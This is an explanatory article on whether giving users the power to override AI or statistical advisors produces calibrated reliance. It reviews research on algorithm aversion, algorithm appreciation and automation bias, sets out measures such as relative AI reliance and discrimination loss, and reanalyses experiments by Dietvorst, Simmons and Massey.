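# Does giving users the power to override an AI advisor produce calibrated reliance?

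## What does it mean to let a user override an AI advisor?

An AI advisor is a system, anything from a statistical formula to a chatbot, that recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it. Override power is that person's ability to change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect. Companies use AI advisors to screen job applicants and forecast sales, and hospitals use them to support clinical decisions. In most medical deployments, the clinician remains the final decision maker, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026).

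Suppose an admissions officer at a business school has to forecast how well an applicant will do. A statistical model built from the records of several hundred past students puts the applicant at the 60th percentile of the class. The officer admires the application essay and would say the 80th. The software lets the officer enter a different number. If the essay reveals something true about the applicant that the model can't access, the change improves the forecast. But the model may already include a score for the essay, in which case the officer has counted it twice and probably made a decent forecast worse.

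Users who can override an AI advisor use that power well if they follow the advisor when it is more likely than they are to be right, and overrule it otherwise. Researchers call this calibrated (or appropriate) reliance. But the power may mostly make people happier to have the system, while their changes fail to improve the decisions or make them worse.

### Forms of control

"Control" can mean at least six things in that admissions office, and a result about one of them need not hold for the rest.

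The office may be free to refuse the model altogether. If it uses the model, the officer may have free adjustment, the right to change any forecast by any amount. Under bounded adjustment, the school limits the size of the changes or the number of applicants whose forecasts the officer may change. Joseph Simmons, a Wharton professor who studies these arrangements, gives an example in *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'* (Knowledge at Wharton): the model predicts a grade average of 3.2, and the user may shift it by 0.1. With a veto on single cases, the officer cannot change the forecast but can set the model aside for one applicant, such as a refugee with no school records, and decide personally.

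Users can also influence the model itself. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists letting users choose the training algorithm as one remedy for people's reluctance to use algorithms, and credits this remedy to Cheng and Chouldechova (2023). Cade Massey, Simmons's colleague, mentions a variant in which staff supply some of their own judgements as inputs. An officer with this kind of influence has a small effect on every forecast but cannot correct individual forecasts.

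Some systems act as well as advise, and users control them by approving or stopping their actions. If the software writes and sends the offer letters, the officer may have to approve each one, or may only have a button that stops them. When the officer is busy elsewhere, letters that need approval wait, but if there is only a stop button, the mistaken ones go out. Simmons gives the example of a self-driving car with some awkward, seldom needed way for the passenger to take over.

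Strictly speaking, refusing to use an AI advisor and having a say in its design are not override power, because neither changes an existing recommendation. The best-known experiments in the field therefore don't test override power in this sense, since they let people refuse an algorithm but do nothing else with it.

### Leaving a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after they see it make a mistake. The term dates from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reported five experiments with nearly 2,400 participants.

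In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of an admissions officer. Their task was to forecast how past MBA students had ranked in their class, using real data such as test scores and interview quality. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each, one watched the model make 15, one did both, and one did neither. Participants then chose to use either only the model's forecasts or only their own for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

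The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's on the MBA task, and 90 to 97% more on a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen both the model and the human perform, although 83% of them had seen the model do better. This may be because seeing errors lowered confidence in the model more consistently than in the human. Seeing the model err lowered participants' confidence ratings for it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human err reliably lowered their ratings for the human in only one.

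The effect was not always large. In the biggest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. The experiments establish that visible errors drive people away from an algorithm, but they did not test what the same people would do if they could keep the model and correct it.

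Later work makes the aversion look less like a fixed attitude to machines. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, attribute part of it to errors that are obvious even to people with limited expertise. Their participants avoided other people after such errors much as they avoided algorithms. The aversion also depends on what people are told is normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, had people judge an admissions process that missed 16 of 30 students who went on to fail. Participants who had read that humans normally did the job rated the misses 0.78 points more serious, on a six-point scale, when an algorithm made them than when a human officer did. Among those who had read that algorithms normally did it, the gap was 0.31.

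Field data on insulin dosing conflict with the 2015 result. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin found that, across 221,000 dosing decisions, patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made a mistake by less than they increased it after making a mistake themselves. A laboratory experiment reconciled the two findings by showing that feedback shifts people towards human judgment when they choose once and towards the algorithm when they choose repeatedly. Someone who can override a stream of recommendations chooses repeatedly, so the 2015 experiments may be a poor guide to their behaviour.

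Researchers also disagree about what counts as aversion. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) reserve the word for people who decline to use an algorithm they know is better. In their experiment the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the human expert 60%, and participants chose the human more often when the consequences of failure were graver. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) point out in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that other writers apply the term to any preference for human judgement, including cases where humans outperform the algorithm. In those cases the preference does not seem to be a mistake.

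### Following the algorithm

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice (163 pounds, when the truth was 164), and let them revise their guess as far as they liked. Participants told that the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. The gap also appeared when people forecast song charts and romantic attraction. The researchers also polled 119 of their colleagues about the romance experiment, who predicted on average that people would prefer the human advice.

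This does not contradict the 2015 paper. Participants in the 2019 experiments had no record of the algorithm's errors, and people in the earlier studies who lacked such a record had also favoured the model or split about evenly. Logg and colleagues found that participants were less likely to choose the algorithm's estimate when the alternative was their own estimate (66%) than when it was another participant's (88%).

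Experience also weakened reliance on algorithmic advice. Seventy US national security professionals, who forecast more often in their work than the 301 laypeople in the comparison group, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals were less accurate than the laypeople. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly off. It gave a 12% chance to a sanctions decision that did happen, so anyone who lowered their estimate toward it became less accurate. The finding is a reason to worry about experts who dismiss advice, but it is weak evidence of how much accuracy they lose in general by doing so.

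People can appreciate an algorithm's advice more than another person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people, so participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted it almost entirely. They moved 34% of the way toward it, compared with 24% toward one other person's guess.

The average reaction to AI across studies is fairly close to neutral. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from two decades of consumer research, found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which has nearly vanished in the most recent years. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports a second meta-analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

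The danger on this side is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it failed to flag, because one relies on it instead of checking. Unlike appreciation of a good algorithm, which can be sensible, automation bias is by definition a failure. People can fall into it even when they are free to reject the advice.

### One remedy for two failures

Letting users override an AI advisor has been proposed as a remedy for both algorithm aversion and automation bias, for different reasons. Sunstein and Gaffe list a desire for agency among the causes of aversion, and Massey and Simmons argue from experiments with modifiable algorithms that even a little control makes people willing to use a model they would otherwise drop. The argument about automation bias is that a person who can reject the AI's advice can stop a mistake when the advice is wrong, particularly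 if that person has private information (relevant facts that the AI lacks).

These two hopes imply different answers to how often users should exercise the power. If the trouble is that people abandon a superior model, users should ideally value the right to change it but hardly ever use it. Massey says in the Knowledge at Wharton interview that in most domains users' changes degrade the model, and Simmons is content if people go along with it 99% of the time. But as a safeguard, the right achieves nothing unless users exercise it when the advisor is wrong. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes over-reliance as deferring to an algorithm despite better judgement or contradictory knowledge of the situation. People who do that need a reason to look harder at the advice, and permission to change it doesn't give them one.

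Massey describes schools that received a model's ranking of applicants and were free to rearrange it. Staff were a little sceptical at first, but over time they came to use the ranking almost unchanged. Someone worried about aversion would see this as a great success, but the record would look much the same if staff had simply stopped checking the ranking, and we can't tell from the anecdote whether they had.

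Users also start with different attitudes toward algorithms. In an investment experiment, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found that roughly equal numbers of people leaned toward algorithms and away from them. Letting users change the forecast might win over the sceptics in such a group without making the enthusiasts any more careful.

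### Four outcomes

A claim that giving users control "works" may concern any of four outcomes. Uptake, which Dietvorst and colleagues measured, is the share of people who choose to use the advisor when they may refuse it. Comfort is how satisfied and confident people feel about the arrangement. The reliance level is how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own judgement. Accuracy is how good the final decisions are.

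A gain in one of these can come without a gain in another. In an experiment on clinical advice, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* found that participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but found no difference in how often they agreed with each.

The same level of reliance can produce different levels of accuracy. In an invented example, the admissions officer and the model each predict whether 100 students will graduate. The model alone gets 80 right and the officer alone gets 65. They disagree about 35 students, and on those the model is right 25 times and the officer 10 times. Suppose the officer overrides the model in 10 of the 35 disagreements and follows it in the other 25. If those 10 are the model's errors, the number of correct forecasts rises from 80 to 90. If the model had all 10 right, it falls to 70, and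 if the officer picks the 10 at random from the 35, it falls to about 76.

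## What is calibrated reliance and how is it measured?

A person's reliance on an AI is calibrated when they follow the AI if it is more likely than they are to be right, and follow their own judgment otherwise. Most experiments check only which of the two turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the common definition, which is that people rely appropriately when they agree with the AI's correct recommendations and disagree with its incorrect ones. Under this definition, a sensible decision that turns out badly is a failure. For example, if an AI is right about nine in ten applicants of some kind, and nothing distinguishes the tenth, an officer who follows it on all ten has done as well as anyone could, but the tenth decision still counts as inappropriate reliance.

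A second invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases makes the measures easier to compare. Judging separately, the AI and a person are both right in 58 cases. Only the AI is right in 22, only the person in 12, and neither in 8. The AI is therefore right in 80 cases and the person in 70. They disagree in the 34 cases where only one of them is right, because when both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer.

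Suppose a discerning user follows the AI in the 22 disagreements where it is right and overrules it in the other 12. That user scores 92. A random user also follows the AI in 22 of the 34 disagreements, but picks them by chance. About 14 of those 22 recommendations will be right, and so will about 4 of the 12 overrides, for a score of about 76.5. The random user would have done better by always following the AI. As with the 100 students above, the two users' scores differ even though their reliance level is the same, at 65% (22 of 34).

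### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation).

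A trust score alone can't show whether a user is well calibrated. Even if trust scores correlated perfectly with how often people follow the AI, people might still follow it in the wrong cases. When Schemmer and colleagues tested people's ability to spot fake hotel reviews, participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct advice but less likely to resist its incorrect advice, though both effects were small.

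Agreement rates have a similar problem, because the discerning user and the random user both end up agreeing with the AI in 88 of the 100 cases. In 66 of those, they had already reached the AI's answer before seeing its advice. Some researchers instead count how often people switch to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it, but that rate is also the same for both users, at 22 out of 34. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, of which eight used agreement rates and eight used switching rates.

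Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, separates the two users, but it can hide large differences between other people. Someone who always follows the AI scores 80, and so does someone who follows it in 14 of the 22 disagreements where it is right and overrules it in 8 of the 12 where it is wrong. The first person doesn't distinguish between the AI's right and wrong answers. The second follows the AI about twice as often when it is right (64%) as when it is wrong (33%), but loses the benefit by overruling it too often. If the AI got worse, the first person would repeat all of its new mistakes, while the second might catch some.

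An overall score of "appropriate reliance", which combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong, can rise even if people get no better at telling the two apart. When an AI is right more often than it is wrong, people can raise the score by following all of its advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. There was no evidence that the explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect. Participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

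### Eight possible sequences

Researchers usually measure the effect of advice by asking a person for a first judgement, showing them the advice, and then letting them decide again. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, so there are eight possible sequences. Raees and Papangelis set out three ways of scoring them.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
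|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
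| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the user's first judgement, so it treats someone who abandoned a correct answer to follow the AI the same as someone who would have been wrong anyway. Even for the discerning user, it counts as over-reliance the 8 cases out of 100 that both the user and the AI got wrong.

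The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, scores only the four sequences in which the person's first judgement differs from the AI's advice. If the first judgement, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. If the person abandons an answer that the AI shared, it is hard to call that reliance on either.

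Cabitza and colleagues proposed the dominance view in 2023 to capture whether the technology's influence on a person helps or harms. It keeps all eight sequences, but some of its labels are odd. For example, it classes a user's switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two views class it as a success.

These choices greatly affect the measured rate. The random user accepts 15.8 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations on average, which is an over-reliance rate of 79% under the traditional view. If we count only the 12 cases in which the user started out right and the AI was wrong, the rate is 65%. An appendix to the review gives another formula, which divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones by all initial disagreements and produces a rate of 23%. A reader can't compare over-reliance rates from two papers without checking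 each paper's denominator.

The review also shows how narrow the evidence is. Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty tested novices, mostly crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online), and by the review's count 45% used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Novices on an unfamiliar task seldom have information that the model lacks, so we can learn little from these studies about the officer who does. Raees and Papangelis add that researchers have rarely studied reliance where users can contest or change the advice.

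### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues replace the single score with two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person adopts the AI's answer when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

$$RAIR = \frac{\text{wrong first judgements corrected by following right advice}}{\text{wrong first judgements that met right advice}}$$

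$$RSR = \frac{\text{right first judgements kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{right first judgements that met wrong advice}}$$

The discerning user scores 100% on both measures. The random user has a RAIR of 65% and an RSR of 35%. These add up to 100%, as they do on average for anyone who follows the AI at random in a fixed share of disagreements, because that person adopts the same share of its right answers as of its wrong ones. A sum clearly above 100% is therefore a sign that the person can tell some of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

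In the 2023 experiment, 200 people each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Without highlights, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. These sum to only 101.5%, about what we'd expect from people who ignored the AI in 70% of disagreements, whether or not it was right. The researchers, however, interpreted the high RSR as evidence that people could largely recognise wrong advice.

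With highlighting, RAIR rose to 38.9%, while RSR fell slightly to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The sum of 108% suggests that participants had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, though the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). On their own, participants judged about 55% of reviews correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Their difficulty judging the reviews may also have made it hard to judge the advice.

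Researchers need to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a change that improves one may worsen the other. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images with an AI's help. Explanations shown with confidence scores raised their relative self-reliance but lowered their relative AI reliance. Together, these results could mean that people listened to the AI less, although the first result alone would suggest that they resisted bad advice better.

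The two measures also show when overriding pays. Let CA be the number of cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, and IA the number where the person starts right and the AI is wrong. If nothing changes in the cases where they agree, the person's involvement beats the AI alone when

$$RSR \times IA > (1 - RAIR) \times CA$$

The left side counts the AI errors the person avoids, and the right side counts the good recommendations they reject. In the 100 cases, IA is 12 and CA is 22. Someone with a RAIR of 90% rejects 2.2 good recommendations, so they need to catch only about a fifth of the AI's 12 correctable errors to avoid more errors than that. The random user rejects 7.8 and would need to catch 65% of the correctable errors, but catches only 35%.

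Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when a user with AI advice performs better than either the user or the AI alone, which many human-AI teams in experiments have failed to do. Whether users can do this depends partly on the kind of errors the AI makes. People may learn to recognise errors that follow a pattern, but if the errors are random, being careful will not help, and the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the user or the AI.

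Asking for a first judgement changes the task. People who have already committed to an answer may stick to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered RAIR in their experiment. At work, users often see the recommendation first, so a company's records may show which recommendations they overrode but not what they would have decided alone. The researchers suggest that a model trained on people's unaided decisions could fill in the missing judgement, though that would also be an approximation.

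### How often, and in which cases

The common definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. The random user scored 76.5, between the person's 70 and the AI's 80, which suggests that the user should have followed the AI more. But of the user's 23.5 errors, 15.8 come from accepting wrong advice and only 7.8 from rejecting right advice, which suggests that the user should have followed it less.

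In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to this contradiction in published experiments and resolve it by separating how often people follow the AI from which cases they follow it in. They also judge a decision by what the person could have expected at the time, and credit Fok and Weld with a similar proposal, "strategy-graded" reliance.

Their framework treats the person's first judgement and the AI's recommendation as two recommendations, from which a decision-maker (usually the same person) chooses one. In symbols, the reliance level is

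$$\gamma = \Pr(\text{final decision} = \text{AI's recommendation} \mid \text{the two recommendations differ})$$

The rational baseline is the best expected score someone can get by always following the AI or always following the person. In the 100 cases, it is 80. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the details of each case and both recommendations, knows how these relate to the truth, and always chooses the recommendation with the higher expected score. If the details reveal who is right in every disagreement, the benchmark is 92, so choosing case by case can add at most 12 points to the baseline.

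The appropriate level of reliance is the ideal decision-maker's, here 65%. People over-rely if their level is higher and under-rely if it is lower. By this definition, the random user neither over-relies nor under-relies.

To find out where a real user's points went, Guo and colleagues imagine the ideal decision-maker having to follow the AI exactly as often as that user does. The ideal decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much better the AI's recommendation is expected to be than the person's, and follows the AI from the top of the list until the quota runs out. Call the resulting score R<sub>m</sub>, the rational benchmark R, the baseline R<sub>0</sub> and the user's actual score B. Then

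$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Researchers can divide these losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to compare experiments with different tasks. The table gives the losses in cases, without this division.

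| User | Disagreements in which the user follows the AI | Score (B) | Best score at that level (R<sub>m</sub>) | Reliance loss, in cases | Discrimination loss, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 22 of 34 | 92 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 22 of 34 | 76.5 | 92 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Random, but follows more often | 28 of 34 | 78.2 | 86 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Always follows the AI | 34 of 34 | 80 | 80 | 12 | 0 |

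All of the random user's loss is discrimination loss, and it is larger than the 12 cases that perfect choices could have added to the AI's score. The user in the last row, who always follows the AI, has no discrimination loss because following every recommendation leaves no choice about which ones to follow. A low discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that a person is good at recognising the AI's errors.

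The framework measures losses in score rather than distance from the ideal reliance level, because if the AI and the person were both guessing, every reliance level would do equally well and a user far from the ideal one would have lost nothing. But it covers only choices between two answers. Suppose an officer would have said the 80th percentile, sees that the model predicts the 60th, and settles on the 65th. The officer has neither followed the model nor overruled it, and Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

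### Three experiments reanalysed

Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. In every group, people with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not detectably improve performance. The researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much.

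Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Participants achieved only a small part of the improvement that better choices would have made possible. If this is typical, telling users to be more sceptical or more trusting won't achieve much, and they need help recognising the cases in which the AI is likely to fail. The two losses aren't fully independent, though, and Guo and colleagues expect that an intervention aimed at one will usually affect the other.

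The second reanalysis covers Lai and Tan's (2019) study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from seeing their judgements. People who used the AI did worse than the AI alone in all conditions, but they had little room to do better than it. Telling participants how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than colouring the influential words did, while reliance loss was similar for the two methods.

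Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others had to make their own first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. According to the main text of the reanalysis, those who judged first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, so they followed the AI at a better rate but were no better at choosing the cases in which to follow it. The result for reliance loss is reversed in the reanalysis's appendix, which repeats the calculation with a different estimate, so the reliance finding is uncertain.

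### When is an override a mistake?

All these measures need some standard of what the user should have done. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, object that researchers often set a standard that nobody could have met. In their example, someone takes an umbrella because of a forecast and then sees no rain. Taking it was a mistake only if leaving it behind was the better choice, given the forecast and the inconvenience of getting wet or carrying it. Likewise, an experiment can show that people misjudged an AI's advice only if a perfectly rational person with the participants' information could have worked out the better choice.

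The score of 92 for the 100 cases is based on the assumption that something in each case reveals who is right. Suppose instead that the only clue is a note on some files saying that records are missing. Among the 34 disagreements, 14 files have the note, and on those the person is right 10 times and the AI 4 times. On the other 20, the AI is right 18 times and the person twice. The best rule is then to overrule the AI when there is a note and follow it otherwise, which gives a score of 86 instead of 92.

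A user who applies that rule perfectly still gets six disagreements wrong. Under the common definition, these would count as four instances of under-reliance and two of over-reliance, although the user could not have avoided any of them. The random user's discrimination loss also shrinks from 15.5 cases to about 8.7, because almost half of what looked like poor judgement was due to missing information.

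The objection also applies to Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the study by Bansal and colleagues, even though Hullman and Hartline co-wrote it. When every case is a different text, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. The main estimate therefore treats the observed outcomes as the full truth about each case, so the ideal decision-maker in effect knows the answers in advance. Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound. They also grouped similar cases together and repeated the analysis to get a lower bound. Discrimination loss was still the main source of loss, which makes the finding more credible. But even in the second estimate, the ideal decision-maker learns from data that the participants never saw, so some of the loss may reflect what participants hadn't been told.

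In the 2024 version of *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman and colleagues describe an imagined study of flight bookings. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants lose 50 cents for every wrong booking decision. They are told that the AI is 80% accurate and see a confidence score, but they aren't told how often flights are late, how to interpret the score, or how their earlier decisions turned out. The imagined study's researchers find that people follow wrong predictions more often when they see explanations, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a rational participant couldn't have worked out when to follow the AI. The researchers could fix this by telling participants the probability that each prediction is right.

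In the 2023 hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants received no figures on the AI's performance and learned the right answers only for two practice reviews. So they had no good way of knowing that half the advice ahead of them would be wrong. Their relative AI reliance was low, but it is hard to say how much of that was an error on their part.

Hullman and colleagues checked how common the problem is in a sample of 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

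To meet the standard, researchers have to tell participants which answers they can give and how each will be scored, and then score them that way. They must also give participants enough information to judge how likely the AI is to be right, through stated probabilities, solved examples or outcome feedback. If they give feedback, their analysis has to account for participants learning during the study. They should also compare the results with the best score possible with the available information, which is often well below 100%.

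These requirements allow for users who know things that aren't on the screen. An experimenter can record people's own judgements before they see the advice, as Guo and colleagues do, and treat these as part of the available information. This matters because private information is one of the main reasons for giving users the power to override. Studies that fall short of the standard are still useful for comparing arrangements. If researchers randomly give some people the power to override, and those people make better decisions than the rest, the researchers can credit the power with the improvement, even if they can't tell which individual overrides were mistakes.

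## Does the power to change a recommendation make people more willing to use the algorithm?

The 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion had people choose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they could not change. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) kept the choice but let some participants change the model's forecasts if they used them. These participants were much more likely to choose the model, and most later experiments found the same effect. The participants who could change the forecasts also forecast better, because the model was more accurate than they were. There is hardly any evidence that their changes improved the model's forecasts.

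### Predicting test scores

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high-school seniors on a standardised maths test, after reading nine facts about each student. The researchers told them that analysts had built a statistical model from the records of thousands of students, that it used only those nine facts, and that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants therefore had no information about the students that the model lacked, and could beat it only by using the same facts better.

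Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was at most 5 percentiles. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and those with an average error above 25 got no bonus. Someone with the model's usual error would earn $2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What people could do with the model's forecasts | Uptake |
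|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Take them unchanged or refuse them | 32% |
| Limit on size | Shift each one by up to 10 percentiles, or refuse them all | 76% |
| Limit on number | Replace 10 of the 20 with any number, or refuse them all | 73% |
| Free adjustment | See each one, then enter any number | No refusal possible |

Except in the free-adjustment condition, participants chose once whether to use the model, before making any forecasts or seeing any of the model's. Those who refused the model never saw its forecasts. Participants who accepted it without the right to adjust its forecasts still had to enter 20 of their own, which did not count.

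People were more than twice as likely to use the model when they could make limited changes to its forecasts. All three groups that could change the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned more than the group that couldn't. No one who could adjust freely had an average error above 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast first seems to have kept people close to it. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for the no-adjustment group, who made their forecasts without seeing the model's.

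Study 2 tested how little freedom to change the model's forecasts would be enough to make people more willing to use it. The researchers gave 816 online workers the same task, with a top bonus of 50 cents, and let some of them adjust the forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Among people who couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those with limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than the limit allowed, on average by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2.

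The researchers detected no difference in uptake between the limits, but there may still be one. With roughly 200 people in each group, the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 12 points between the loosest and tightest limits. Even a gap that large would be only half the increase in willingness from having any control at all.

### More users, or better forecasts?

People who can adjust a model might do better because more of them use it or because they correct it well. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that in Studies 1 and 2, the group that couldn't adjust the model did worse because fewer of its members used it, not because they were worse forecasters. People who refused the model were much more likely to make very large errors. But neither study cleanly measures the effect of the corrections, because the people who accept an adjustable model may differ from those who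 accept a fixed one.

Study 3 solved this by requiring participants to use the model. In the first round, 818 online workers made ten forecasts. Half of them, chosen at random, had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. People who could not change the forecasts made smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely (p = 0.021). Errors in the 10-percentile group fell between the two and did not differ detectably from either.

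The financial loss was tiny, with an average bonus of about 18 cents instead of 19. But this is the paper's most telling result on whether override power improves decisions. Participants were all already using a model that forecast better than they did, they had no information that it lacked, and letting them freely change its forecasts made the final forecasts worse.

Before learning their results, participants who could adjust the forecasts were clearly more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't, and limiting the adjustments made no detectable difference to their satisfaction. They were also slightly more confident that the process had performed well, but this difference could be due to chance. Free adjustment nevertheless lowered accuracy over the same ten forecasts.

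The researchers then told participants their average error and earnings, and let them choose a method for ten more forecasts. Everyone could use the model unchanged, rely only on themselves, or use an adjustable version of the model. The adjustable version had the 10-percentile limit for some participants and no limit for others.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
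|---|---|
| Bounded adjustment | 17.90 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Free adjustment | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

Bounded adjustment has the smallest error in the table, but the difference between it and the unchanged model could easily be due to chance (p = 0.331), so this is not evidence that small corrections help. The evidence that bounded adjustment is more accurate than free adjustment is stronger. People chose their own method, which could bias the comparison, but they were randomly assigned the adjustable version they could choose, and the groups offered the bounded version did better overall. People who adjusted freely moved the forecasts further from the model, by 7.7 percentiles on average instead of 5.0, which made the forecasts less accurate.

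In every group, more than 80% of people used the model in some form in this second round, although they had just learned how far off the first ten forecasts had been. Similar feedback drove people away from the model in the 2015 experiments, where they could not adjust it. People who had worked under the 10-percentile limit were about as likely to choose the same method again (53%) as people who had adjusted freely (51%).

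Being able to adjust the model also seemed to make people more willing to use it unchanged later. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged before. They also had a higher opinion of its accuracy relative to their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may improve people's opinion of the model. A simpler explanation, which the researchers partly acknowledge, is that people who had been forced to use the model had made no forecasts themselves, so they had received no feedback on their own performance and could go on believing that they would do well.

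### A person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's

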